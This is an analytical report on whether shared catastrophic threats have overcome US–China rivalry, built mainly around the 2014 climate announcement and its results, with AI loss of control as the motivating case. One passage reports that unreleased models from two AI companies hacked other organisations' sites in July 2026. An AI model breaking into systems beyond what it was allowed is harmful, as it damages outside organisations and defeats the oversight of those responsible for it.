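# Have shared catastrophic threats overcome US–China rivalry? The record in climate and pandemics, and what it says about AI

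## What does the claim say, and what would count as a threat overcoming rivalry?

The United States and China compete over trade, technology and military power, but they also face some of the same dangers, such as climate change and new viruses. In 2025 and 2026, scientists, former officials and commentators on both sides added the danger that people might lose control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many of them argued that fear of a common catastrophe can make rivals cooperate. Supporters of this shared-threat claim often cite climate diplomacy and disease control as proof that this has happened before.

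### Who makes the claim

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, is one of the fullest recent statements of the claim. It appeared in September, shortly before a planned dialogue between the two governments on AI. It mainly argues that "mutual trust is not a prerequisite" for serious talks, since both sides need only understand how severe the danger is. It reasons that Beijing would be interested because the Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI system that spread chaos across the country would threaten its rule. The Party probably expects such a system to come from an American laboratory that is rushing, because it believes it has its own laboratories under control. The think tank infers this motive. Its direct evidence is thinner and consists of a speech in which Xi Jinping,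 China's president, asked that AI stay "always under human control", and a post by the state broadcaster setting out terms for talks.

Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), makes a more modest claim in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). He writes that a shared perception of threat may be enough to bring even strategic rivals "to the table". In earlier remarks reported by MIT Sloan, the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton put the idea more simply: "We're all in the same boat with respect to the existential threat", so everyone ought to be able to cooperate against it.

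Chinese scholars make the argument too. Xiao (2026), at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that AI is one of the few areas left where meaningful cooperation is possible. Wong (2026), a philosopher writing from Hong Kong, bases the case on a shared interest in survival in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* and proposes joint assessment of the risks. On the American side, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe in *Ahead of Beijing* how they made the case in Shanghai and Beijing that April, telling their hosts that common cause on this risk "is not a concession". Two of the three are former national security officials, but they went as private experts, in the kind of unofficial exchange that diplomats call Track II.

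A newspaper column, Oman Observer's *US, China have a common foe. It’s not the USSR* (2026), draws a comparison with 1972, when Richard Nixon and Mao Zedong formed a tacit alliance against the Soviet Union. The comparison makes the claim look stronger than it is, because the danger in 1972 was a third state, and each partner strengthened its position against Moscow by siding with the other. Cooperating on a virus or climate change gives neither country an ally against an enemy, and an AI system that escapes control might come from the rival's own laboratories.

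### What the rivalry is about, and what the danger is

Strategic competition means rivalry between states over lasting power and position, in which each judges a deal partly by what it does for the other. A state may therefore refuse a deal that would benefit both sides if the other would gain more. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) finds this problem in AI. It argues that both countries want the human race to survive, but that their interests diverge over the outcomes between the best and the worst, which raise questions about "relative gains and the distribution of power".

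Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an advanced AI system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses a similar definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some of the experts it cites think this is implausible, while others think it could lead to human extinction. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that neither the AI literature nor other safety-critical industries offer a clear common definition of the term. Two governments could therefore sign a statement about loss of control and have different events in mind.

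The danger became easier to picture in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, disclosed that models they had not yet released had hacked into other organisations' sites. The Center for American Progress wants American officials to open the talks with a technical briefing on the OpenAI incident, because it thinks evidence will persuade Beijing better than argument.

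### Fear that leads to talk and fear that leads to restraint

The claim that a shared threat can overcome rivalry has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, fear of a common catastrophe leads rivals to talk. In the strong version, it leads them to accept restraint, giving up something of value in the rivalry to reduce the common danger.

Most advocates defend the weak version of the claim. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University says in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) that a formal agreement may be near impossible, and that Donald Trump and Xi need only acknowledge that AI endangers both countries. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want a modest exchange of technical practice, without negotiations over American export controls or anything like an arms-control treaty. University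 of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) rules out restraint, arguing that the United States can have a security interest in the matter without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing its own development.

The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman made the boldest statement of the strong version in 2025. In *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, he predicts that the two countries will compete fiercely and also cooperate more deeply than they have ever tried to, because they "will have no choice". He and his adviser Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, want the two countries to build a common "trust adjudicator" into every AI-enabled product, which would check each action against national laws and basic moral principles before the machine could carry it out. Friedman grants that neither country will be eager for constraints that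 slow its AI industry, and that the scheme may prove impossible. His "no choice" describes what he thinks the danger requires, which leaves open the disputed question of whether governments do what a danger requires.

The Center for American Progress takes a position between the two versions. It asks for an emergency line, an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the presidents. None of these would slow anyone down, but the underlying aim is "pacing the frontier", which means moderating the speed at which companies develop the most capable models. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter urging Washington to support international efforts to do this. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, answered on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese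 won't pause." A government could fully accept the warning about AI and still give that answer, because the objection is about what the rival will do.

The dispute over chips also shows this difficulty. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a September 2026 essay that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, but also that Washington should keep China from buying the most advanced AI chips. ABC News reports that China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Amodei feared the shared danger and also wanted China to stay behind, and Beijing responded mainly to the second position.

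The analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) think the two countries have to overcome their distrust, while the Center for American Progress thinks they can cooperate despite it. Part of this disagreement disappears once we specify the kind of cooperation. Officials who distrust each other can still hold a meeting, but they are unlikely to slow a strategic industry in return for a promise they can't check. For this reason, Brundage and Werner say the two countries will have to make their commitments verifiable, probably by tracking the use of computing power.

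Some sceptics reject even the weak version as a guide to policy. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) argues that the American focus on catastrophic risk in AI diplomacy with China is counterproductive because it leaves China free to win over other countries with a more positive vision of the technology.

### Four depths of cooperation

"Cooperation" is too broad a term to be useful unless it is graded by depth. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) distinguish coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals independently, from collaboration, in which they pursue common goals jointly. This report splits coordination into talk and independent work, and adds restraint, which gives four depths of cooperation.

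| Depth | What the two states do | A proposal for AI at this depth |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | Exchange views, information or warnings | An emergency line between the capitals |
| Parallel action | Work on the same problem at the same time, each by its own plan | Each country publishes its own research on controlling AI |
| Joint action | Work to a common plan, with shared staff, data or equipment | Joint testing of models for dangerous capabilities |
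| Costly restraint | Give up something of value in the rivalry for the sake of the common danger | Slower development of the most capable models |

The order is approximate. A state can hold back without a common plan, and joint action can also weaken a state's position in the rivalry. Bucknall and colleagues list what a government may fear from joint AI safety research: the work could make dangerous systems more capable, help the rival more than the government's own side, expose secrets, or let the rival plant a hidden flaw in shared infrastructure.

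Rivals can also cooperate on a deadly subject without giving up much. In the early 1960s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of its permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Washington wanted Soviet weapons to be safe from accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about its own weapons. Sharing the design was sensible and possibly important, but it did not require either country to show restraint.

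### Four tests

To judge whether a danger overcame rivalry in a particular case, one has to ask four things.

One test is whether both leaderships saw a common danger. Leaders with the power to commit each state had to believe that the danger threatened their own country and that the other side's help mattered. It is not enough that the danger existed or that scientists in both countries had measured it. Both leaderships also had to fear the same thing. If American leaders fear Chinese AI and Chinese leaders fear American AI, each side fears its rival, which is ordinary competition. The Center for American Progress itself cites a researcher, Zilan Qian, who finds many different Chinese definitions of "loss of control".

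The hardest question to answer is whether the two countries did anything they would not have done anyway, because nobody can observe the world in which the danger was absent. Governments like to present existing plans as the result of a summit. They also have reasons to cooperate that are unrelated to the threat. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the consultant George Chen said of farm trade that both sides may want to start with something relatively easy so as to show results. Safety talks can serve the same purpose. The useful evidence is whether the action was already in a domestic plan before the agreement, or whether policy changed direction after it.

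One test of whether a shared threat overcame rivalry is whether either state gave up an advantage over the other that it would otherwise have kept or sought. Spending alone doesn't settle this, because a government can spend billions on a problem without changing its position relative to its rival, while a small disclosure of technical data may change it.

One test is whether cooperation lasted when relations worsened. Cooperation while two governments are getting on well is weak evidence that fear of a shared threat can overcome rivalry, because the rivalry is putting little pressure on it. The evidence is stronger when one side is angry about something else and has to decide whether to protect the joint work or use it as leverage. Diplomats call using it as leverage "linkage", which means making cooperation on one issue depend on the other side's conduct on another.

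The weak version of the claim requires that a shared fear lead the United States and China to hold talks they would not otherwise have held. The strong version also requires them to give something up in order to cooperate. For a threat to override rivalry, it must also keep them cooperating through a quarrel.

### Relations in 2014, 2020 and 2026

US–China relations differed greatly across the three dates. *中美关系下一程* (2026), a survey of relations in the Chinese magazine 凤凰周刊 (Phoenix Weekly), recalls 2015 as a time when engagement, cooperation and globalisation still marked relations despite disagreements, and 2014 belongs to the same period. By 2020 the two countries had been through a trade war. According to Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, the first Trump administration began restricting semiconductor exports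 to China that year, and the Biden administration later expanded the controls four times. In August 2020 Trump also moved to force the sale of the Chinese-owned app TikTok. In 2026 the leaders were on warm terms, but their countries continued to compete. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Ng reports a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027. Beijing's official phrase, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw new American curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal straining the détente. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) judges that Beijing is working on its long-term competitive position rather than seeking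 breakthroughs.

### Why climate, Ebola and COVID-19

Greminger lists four precedents: the ozone layer, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation. Climate and disease suit a study of the US and China because the two countries have their own record on both, whereas the best-known nuclear precedents concern Washington and Moscow. That record includes the joint announcement of 12 November 2014, in which Barack Obama and Xi set out each country's planned climate targets; the effort against Ebola in West Africa in 2014–15; and the breakdown over COVID-19. Yang (2026) also makes a case for the disease analogy in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, arguing that a Cold War hotline suits weapons that a few states keep in known places under a chain of command, while AI capability spreads across borders through companies and their users, more like an infection.

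How much three cases can show depends on how the claim is worded. The claim that a catastrophe threatening both countries will make them cooperate is a general rule, as is Friedman's "no choice." One clear failure refutes such a rule, but only if both leaderships saw the danger as shared, since otherwise the rule did not apply. Three successes would not establish it, because a fourth case could still go the other way. Greminger's "may be sufficient" needs only one genuine success to confirm it. No number of failures can refute it, so it gives little help in predicting what the two governments will do about AI.

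There are also fewer independent cases than there seem to be, because the climate announcement and the Ebola effort came in the same season of 2014, under the same two presidents, during the calmer period of the relationship. COVID-19 arrived under a different American president, after the trade war, and the first known outbreak was in China. Any of those differences might explain why the two countries cooperated less well in 2020 than in 2014, whatever their leaders felt about the danger.

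## How was the 2014 climate announcement reached, and was fear of climate change the reason?

In 2009, five years before the joint announcement, the United States and China faced the same danger and got on somewhat better. Yet they left that year's UN climate conference in Copenhagen with only a weak accord, which the conference refused to adopt. Comparing 2009 with 2014 therefore helps show whether fear of climate change produced the later deal.

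### The same danger in 2009

The two governments disagreed about who had to act. A 1992 UN treaty had sorted countries into developed and developing, and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol set emission limits for the developed ones only. Todd Stern, the American climate envoy from 2009 to 2016, calls this division a "firewall" in an oral history, Georgetown University's *Todd Stern* (2019). The US Senate had resolved in 1997 to oppose any agreement that left developing countries out, and China was the one that worried senators most. Chinese officials replied that the West had caused most of the warming and should move first.

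Before the conference, people on both sides tried to work around this. Secret talks had produced a draft climate memorandum, but the two governments did not sign it. Taipei Times (2009) quoted one of the organisers of the talks predicting a substantive accord by the autumn. In March 2009 Stern told his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua of the state planning agency, that climate could become a "positive pillar" in a difficult relationship.

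At Copenhagen that December, the Chinese premier, Wen Jiabao, sent an official in his place to the small meeting where other leaders were trying to rescue a text. Stern recalls that Obama's party heard Wen was meeting the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa, and that Obama walked in unannounced and asked them to make room. Within about an hour China conceded two points it had always refused. It accepted some international review of developing countries' reports on their emissions, and it agreed that countries would submit their targets to the UN. The full conference only "took note" of the accord. Each country kept the 2020 target it had set itself. China's was to cut its carbon emissions per unit of economic output by 40–45%, and the American target was to cut total emissions to 17% below their 2005 level.

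China-US Focus' *The Path to Paris* (2021), a Chinese analysis of the period, says tension rose after 2013 as the two countries quarrelled over the East and South China Seas, cybersecurity and trade rules. They made their climate deal while relations were getting worse, which fits the claim that a shared threat can overcome rivalry. But they had failed to reach one earlier, when relations were better and the danger was already well known, so the danger cannot be the whole explanation.

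The kind of deal on offer had changed since Copenhagen, where China would not accept legally binding limits and the United States would not accept them unless China did. At the UN talks in Warsaw in 2013, governments replaced the word "commitments" with "contributions", meaning plans that each country would write for itself. Forest Trends' *How The Warsaw Climate Talks Spawned The New China-US Climate Deal* (2014) argues that this change, more than the meeting in Beijing, transformed climate diplomacy. The change let China announce a target without accepting the legal duties of a rich country, and let Obama announce one without Senate approval.

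### Nine months of secret talks

The two governments began with smaller matters. In April 2013 John Kerry, Obama's new secretary of state, set up a joint working group on climate with China, which took on projects in vehicles, power grids, carbon capture and energy efficiency. In June, at the Sunnylands estate in California, Obama and Xi agreed to work together against hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are used as coolants in refrigerators and air conditioners. Manufacturers had adopted HFCs to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but HFCs trap heat strongly. The agreement covered only this group of gases, and the Montreal Protocol, the existing treaty on ozone, already offered a way to control them. American officials took the agreement as a sign that China might be open to more, according to a news report in The Irrawaddy.

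In January 2014 Kerry asked Stern what they should do next. Someone on Stern's staff suggested that the two presidents jointly announce the targets they would bring to the UN conference in Paris in 2015. They could do it in November 2014, when Obama would be in Beijing for the APEC summit of Pacific economies. Stern liked the idea but doubted that China, with its ties to the bloc of developing countries, would want to "walk down the aisle" with the United States.

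*How a deal was sealed*, by the journalist Jeff Goodell, reconstructs what followed. Stern called Xie in February, and Kerry raised the plan with Xi in Beijing a few days later. John Podesta, who ran climate policy in the White House, recalled that the Chinese found it interesting "but they were not eager to pursue it". In March Obama wrote to Xi about several subjects, including North Korea and the South China Sea, and proposed that both countries make serious pledges for the years after 2020. When the presidents met in The Hague later that month, Xi was still noncommittal.

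Obama had more to offer by June, when his Environmental Protection Agency proposed rules to cut carbon emissions from power plants by 30% by 2030. A few weeks later Podesta and Stern spent a day in Beijing discussing with Chinese officials what different levels of reduction would cost. Xie and Zhang Gaoli, the vice-premier in charge of climate policy, told them that a deal might be possible in 2015 but not sooner. In early September Obama sent a second letter about what his November visit could achieve. Later that month Zhang asked to see him at the UN in New York and told him that Xi had decided to go ahead and wanted to announce the deal in Beijing.

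The Americans did not learn until the last week of October that China would promise a peak in emissions by about 2030. They wanted an earlier year, but the Chinese told them that the Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body, had already approved that date. Podesta and Stern expected critics to accuse them of allowing 16 more years of rising pollution. They knew China also had an internal goal for non-fossil energy, and they pressed the Chinese to publish it. The Chinese hesitated. They also wanted the announcement to describe the different duties of developed and developing countries in terms the Americans could not accept.

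The two sides still had no deal when Obama set off for Beijing, and they settled the last details the day before the summit. China agreed to publish the energy goal and to say it would try to peak its emissions early, and the text kept a distinction between developed and developing countries. At a forum reported in China Daily's *Green revolution quickens China's carbon goal* (2018), Xie and Stern recalled that Xie had insisted on "around 2030" instead of "by 2030" because he was not confident of meeting the date. Nobody had leaked the talks in nine months, and the announcement on 12 November astonished the press.

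Xie gave a different account in an interview soon afterwards, Dialogue Earth's *Climate targets will drive sustainable development, says China’s chief climate negotiator*. He said that each country had decided its own targets from the start, "which put both sides at ease". The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear, because Chinese leaders had already chosen the target year when the Americans first saw it, and the Americans could not change it. The Americans gained publicity for an existing goal by bargaining, along with a promise to try to do better than the main target.

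### What the two presidents announced

The *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014) called climate change "one of the greatest threats facing humanity". The United States said it intended to cut its emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level in 2025 and make best efforts to reach 28%. China said it intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, with best efforts to peak earlier, and the non-fossil share of its primary energy to rise to around 20% by 2030. Primary energy is all the energy a country uses, including fuel for transport and factories as well as electricity. The American target covered all greenhouse gases, while China's covered only carbon dioxide and did not specify how high emissions could rise before peaking.

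The announcement included no penalties for missing a target and no inspections. Reason's *U.S.- China Climate Deal*, a sceptical commentary, pointed out that the text repeatedly used "intends" to avoid creating new obligations. Any force the targets had would come from each country's own laws. In another version of his interview, ChinaFile's *Clearing the Air With a Sino-U.S. Climate Pact*, Xie said that China would write its targets into its five-year plans, which its legislature makes legally binding. Obama had to rely on regulations that the courts could strike down and a successor could cancel, as Trump later set out to do. The political scientist David Victor told Goodell it was unclear whether this was "an Obama climate agreement or a US climate agreement".

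The two countries would therefore pursue their targets in parallel, but the announcement also included some joint action. The two governments extended their Clean Energy Research Center for another five years and planned a large project in China to store carbon dioxide underground, to which they would commit equal funding. These projects were small compared with the national targets, but they needed shared money and staff.

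### How much of it was new?

Mitch McConnell, soon to become Senate majority leader, complained that the deal required China "to do nothing at all for 16 years" while emission rules damaged his state. Brookings' *The US-China Climate Deal* (2014) answered that China's emissions could peak in 2030 only if it began changing its energy system at once, which would hurt mining jobs and heavy industry. Both could be partly right, because a target can be hard to meet and still add little to what a government already plans.

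Keck (2014), in *The Faux US-China Climate Deal*, argued that China had promised nothing new. In June 2014 He Jiankun, who chaired China's advisory committee on climate change, had told a conference that China's emissions would peak in 2030 and that non-fossil sources would then supply 20–25% of its energy. The share China later announced was at the bottom of that range. He Jiankun soon added that the figures were a proposal by experts and "not yet a government decision", but Keck thought a Chinese official was unlikely to give such figures unless a decision was close.

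Analysts soon tried to measure how far the targets went beyond existing policy. *China and US increase climate ambition* (2014), by Climate Action Tracker, a group of research institutes, appeared on the day of the announcement. *China, US and EU post-2020 plans reduce projected warming* (Hare, Rocha and colleagues, 2014) gave fuller estimates in December. The White House made its own case in a fact sheet, which IEAGHG's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation* (2014) reproduces.

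| Target | Where existing policy was heading | What the target would add |
|---|---|---|
| China's emissions peak around 2030 | 14.8–15.1 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2030 (Hare and colleagues) | 13.8–14.8 billion tonnes in 2030 (Hare and colleagues) |
| China's non-fossil energy around 20% by 2030 | 16–17% by 2030 (Climate Action Tracker) | 3–4 percentage points |
| US emissions 26–28% below 2005 by 2025 | Average cuts of 1.2% a year from 2005 to 2020, if the US met its 2020 goal (White House) | Cuts of 2.3–2.8% a year from 2020 to 2025 (White House) |

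By these figures, the peak would have reduced China's emissions in 2030 by between zero and 1.3 billion tonnes. The energy target was also modest. China already planned to raise its non-fossil share of energy from 9.8% in 2013 to 15% in 2020, about three-quarters of a percentage point a year, and the new target required only half a point a year after that. The White House estimated that meeting it would still take 800–1,000 gigawatts of new nuclear, wind, solar and other zero-emission capacity, close to the total generating capacity of the United States.

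Other forecasters disagreed widely about what China would have done anyway. The Global Energy Institute, which called the peak business as usual, cited an International Energy Agency forecast of a peak shortly after 2030 and an ExxonMobil forecast of one in 2025. C2ES's *China's Contribution to the Paris Climate Agreement* calculated that a 2030 peak would put emissions at least 14% below the most optimistic business-as-usual projection. *Carbon emissions in China* (Zhang, Karplus and colleagues, October 2014) found that emissions would peak about ten years earlier under China's newly announced policies than under a continuation of its older ones. If the study was right, China was really changing course, but had begun doing so at home before the summit with Obama.

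Keck admitted that the months of secret talks were a weakness in his argument. He Jiankun spoke in June, after Stern's call and Obama's first letter, so American pressure might already have affected Chinese planning. Xie's explanation makes this less likely. *Anticipating COP 21, The US-China announcement on climate change*, a review of Chinese commentary, reports that Xie said the government had combined several Chinese studies, whose estimates of the peak ran from 2025 to 2035, and settled on 2030. The American negotiators then asked for an earlier date and did not get it.

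The American target was roughly in line with Obama's earlier goals of 17% by 2020 and 83% by 2050, according to *A detailed look at the US and China's historic climate deal* (Hope, 2014). But the United States was not yet on track to meet those goals. Hare and colleagues estimated that the policies already in force would cut emissions by only about 6% by 2020. Planned rules could close that gap, but the 2025 target would need further rules.

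### Why each side wanted it

The Americans seem to have acted partly because they feared climate change. They proposed the deal, wrote the letters and kept asking for seven months while Chinese leaders hesitated. Podesta had concluded that nothing the United States did at home would matter without wider cooperation, and that the Paris conference would probably fail unless China was willing to negotiate. The shared-threat claim predicts this reasoning, because a country that fears a common danger should seek help from a rival that can make that danger worse.

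Obama had other reasons. His party had lost control of the Senate a week earlier, and a deal with China needed no vote in Congress. The Irrawaddy's report describes the deal as a way for him to secure his legacy and show that he still had influence abroad. His administration also expected emissions cuts to do more good than harm, estimating the net benefits of its power-plant rules at $55–93 billion, mainly from better public health.

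Chinese officials acknowledged the danger. Xie called China one of the biggest victims of climate change and said that extreme weather had, on average, killed 2,000 people there and cost the country 200 billion yuan a year over the previous decade. But he gave these figures when arguing that rich countries should pay for the damage. When asked about the emissions target, he talked about smog, an economy that wasted energy, and the discontent that would follow if China went on growing in the same way.

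Smog was a more pressing political problem than climate change. Goodell cites a study that linked air pollution to 1.2 million premature deaths in China in 2010, 600 times Xie's annual figure for deaths from extreme weather. The methods differ, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. Li Shuo of Greenpeace told Goodell that nobody in China denied climate change but that the country had "more immediate problems". The American negotiators understood this and argued that cutting carbon would clean the air and make the regime more secure. Coal causes both smog and climate change, so one policy could address both. But a city that burns less coal gets cleaner air whatever the United States does. Smog therefore gave China a reason to act on its own, and does little to show that rivals will cooperate against a common danger.

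Economic reform was another domestic motive. Xie agreed with an interviewer that the deeper purpose of the targets was to force changes in the economy, and he expected them to favour high-tech industries and renewable energy. State-owned companies in coal, steel, oil and power had resisted such changes. ChinaFile's *The Domestic Politics of the U.S.-China Climate Change Announcement* suggests that Chinese leaders used the joint announcement to gain leverage over these companies. Slower growth and too many steel mills and coal mines had also made it cheaper to limit emissions than it would have been in 2009, as China-US Focus notes.

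China could have published the same targets alone, so none of this explains why it wanted to announce them with the United States. It did so partly to raise its standing. China was hosting the APEC summit and wanted a success, and after Copenhagen it wanted a better reputation in climate talks. Xi was also promoting a "new model of great power relations", in which the two countries would deal with each other as major powers, and Chinese officials held up the climate deal as an example. The law firm blog Inside Energy & Environment noted that *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, led with the two presidents' talks in general and put the emissions targets on page 2. The blog concluded that the deal mattered in China mainly as evidence of the country's stature.

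Acting together also took away an excuse for inaction in both countries. For years American opponents of climate policy had said it was pointless to cut emissions while China did nothing, and Chinese officials had pointed to the failures of the rich countries. The economist Billy Pizer says the two governments saw their choices as "inextricably linked" and looked for ways to reinforce each other's efforts. Of all the motives, this one comes closest to full cooperation, because each side's promise made the other's easier to defend at home.

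McConnell saw the deal as part of a strategic competition in which China gained and the United States lost. Neither government accepted that it was falling behind. Each chose a target that it believed would serve its own country, so the announcement did not require restraint that would hurt either one. Fear of climate change gave the Americans a reason to propose it, and China's domestic problems made it easy for Xi to accept. The announcement shows that rivals can coordinate on a common danger when each has good reasons of its own to act.

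### The effect on Paris

In NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (II)*, Stern calls the announcement the "single most important event" in the push towards the Paris Agreement, the 2015 accord under which each country sets its own emissions target. He says officials from both rich and poor countries told him that when they saw the two presidents together, they believed for the first time that Paris would succeed. In Brookings' *Unpacking the Paris Climate Conference* (2015), he adds that other governments then began to produce their own targets, and that 186 countries had done so by the time of the conference. Stern negotiated the deal and has an interest in its importance, but the text of the Paris Agreement supports him in one respect. It repeats the formula Obama and Xi accepted in 2014, "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities, in light of different national circumstances".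 China valued the first part, which recognised that rich countries owed more. The last part allowed a country's duties to change as it grew richer, which the United States had wanted since Kyoto.

Other causes also contributed. Governments had already agreed to write their own plans, and the European Union had announced its target in October 2014, before the United States and China. The joint announcement did not end the old quarrel. Stern describes a UN meeting in October 2015 as very acrimonious, with developing countries opposing much of what the United States wanted. He credits the recovery to skilful French chairmanship and a coalition of more than 100 countries that demanded a strong agreement. Hare and colleagues estimated that the new American, Chinese and European targets together would reduce warming by 0.2–0.4°C, but that the world would still be on course for about 3°C.

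The two presidents issued further joint statements in September 2015 and March 2016. In September 2016 they announced together that both countries had approved the Paris Agreement, which helped it enter into force within seven months of opening for signature. Earlier, on the last day of the Paris negotiations, Stern found that the final draft said developed countries "shall" cut their emissions, where every previous draft had said "should". The change would have made the targets legally binding, which the Obama administration was determined to avoid. It took 90 minutes to persuade the other delegations that the word was a mistake, and the Chinese helped the Americans get it removed.

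## What became of the 2014 climate commitments and the cooperation around them?

The United States missed the target it announced in 2014. China met one of its two targets five years early and may already have met the other. This progress came while the talks and joint projects promised alongside the targets were breaking down, which suggests meeting the targets depended very little on the cooperation.

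### The results

The American deadline was 2025. Rhodium Group, a research firm that models the US energy system, estimates that US emissions rose 2.4% that year, to 18% below their 2005 level. For China, *Q&A* (Patel, 2026), a guide to the country's latest five-year plan, gives the official figure for non-fossil energy. *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* (Myllyvirta, 2026) estimates the country's carbon dioxide emissions from official and commercial data.

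| Target announced in 2014 | Result | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| US net emissions 26–28% below 2005 in 2025 | 18% below in 2025 | Rhodium Group |
| Non-fossil sources around 20% of China's energy by 2030 | 21.7% in 2025 | Patel |
| China's carbon dioxide emissions peak around 2030, or earlier | Flat or falling since March 2024 | Myllyvirta |

The United States made about two-thirds of the emissions cut it had promised. Unusual conditions in 2025 explain little of the shortfall. A cold winter raised demand for heating that year, and higher natural gas prices led power companies to burn more coal. Without that year's rise, emissions would still have been only about 20% below their 2005 level.

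American emissions have fallen since the mid-2000s mainly because power companies replaced coal, first with natural gas and more recently with renewables, as TerraDaily reports. Government policy and more efficient cars and appliances also helped, so Obama's rules may account for some of the decline. But power companies would have had the same reasons to give up coal even if China had promised nothing.

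Asia Society, writing during Joe Biden's presidency, expected the United States to miss Obama's 2025 target because of time lost in Trump's first term. Trump's second term began too late to affect the outcome much. Rhodium Group finds that his new policies had no meaningful effect on emissions in 2025, but it expects the effect to grow. In 2024 it projected that emissions would be 38–56% below 2005 levels by 2035, and a year later it lowered the range to 26–35%. *Taking Stock 2026* (Kolus, King and colleagues, 2026) projects a cut of 26–29% by 2030 under current policy, so the country would reach Obama's target about five years late. In May 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also delayed limits on HFCs, the coolants that Obama and Xi agreed to reduce in 2013, by two to six years.

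China's non-fossil share rose by about one percentage point a year between 2013 and 2025, twice the pace that the 2014 target required after 2020. The government had brought the 20% goal forward to 2025 in its own five-year plan, as S&P Global notes, and it now aims for 25% by 2030.

It is harder to say whether China's carbon dioxide emissions have peaked. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China’s CO2 emissions have now been ‘flat or falling’*, estimated that they fell 0.3% in 2025. They then rose 2% in the first quarter of 2026 and fell 1% in the second and 3.1% in the third, leaving them 0.5% lower for the year to date. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a 0.9% fall for the whole year but reports slight growth in both 2024 and 2025. The two sources disagree about when emissions were highest, though both find that growth has almost stopped.

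Part of the fall in 2026 came from the war with Iran, which disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. Glen Peters, a Global Carbon Project scientist, warns that a one-year drop marks a peak only if structural change is behind it. Some of the change is structural. Electric vehicles made up 67% of Chinese car sales in September, and in the third quarter solar, wind and nuclear output grew more than twice as much as electricity demand.

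Coal is the main reason for doubt. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026*, counts 204 gigawatts of new coal-fired capacity under construction. In 2021 Xi promised to reduce coal use gradually between 2026 and 2030, but the government now aims only for a plateau. Emissions could rise for a few years and China would still meet a target of peaking around 2030. That fits Keck's view that China had promised little, though the 2014 forecasts did not settle whether that was true.

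China's success owes most to its own industrial policy. Li Shuo, who had moved from Greenpeace to the Asia Society Policy Institute, told Patel that clean technology growth was increasingly driving emissions cuts, more than official climate controls were. Clean energy produced more than a third of China's economic growth in 2025. A slump in construction has also reduced cement and steel output, and electric vehicles reduce the need for imported oil. China had all these reasons to act without the United States. The 2014 deal may have helped Chinese reformers against state-owned companies at the start, but its target of 20% non-fossil energy by 2030 can't explain why China had already reached 21.7% in 2025.

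Both governments also control the figures that others use to judge them. China aimed to cut its carbon emissions per unit of economic output by 18% between 2020 and 2025, and it reported a cut of 17.7%. Myllyvirta calculates that the cut was only 12% by the method China used when it set the target. The new method also counts emissions from industrial processes such as cement-making, and he told Patel that it leaves room for total emissions to rise by 3–6% over the next five years.

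The US EPA released its greenhouse gas inventory for 2023 only after a freedom of information request. CBS News reported that it showed gross emissions, before subtracting what forests and soils absorb, about 17% below 2005 levels. Rhodium Group doubts that the Trump administration will publish another inventory. An unofficial substitute, *Greenhouse Gas Inventory and Analysis for the United States* (Desai, Camobreco and colleagues, 2026), puts net emissions in 2024 at 5.3 billion tonnes, slightly more than in 2023.

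### Washington leaves, returns and leaves again

Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. A country can't give notice until three years after the agreement takes effect for it, and must then wait another year. The exit therefore took effect on 4 November 2020, according to 21st Century Chronicle. This was the day after the election that Trump lost to Biden. Biden brought the country back on 19 February 2021 and promised to cut emissions by 50–52% by 2030, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

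Trump gave notice of withdrawal again a week after he returned to office in January 2025. The official record of that notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), lists 27 January 2026 as the date of the second exit.

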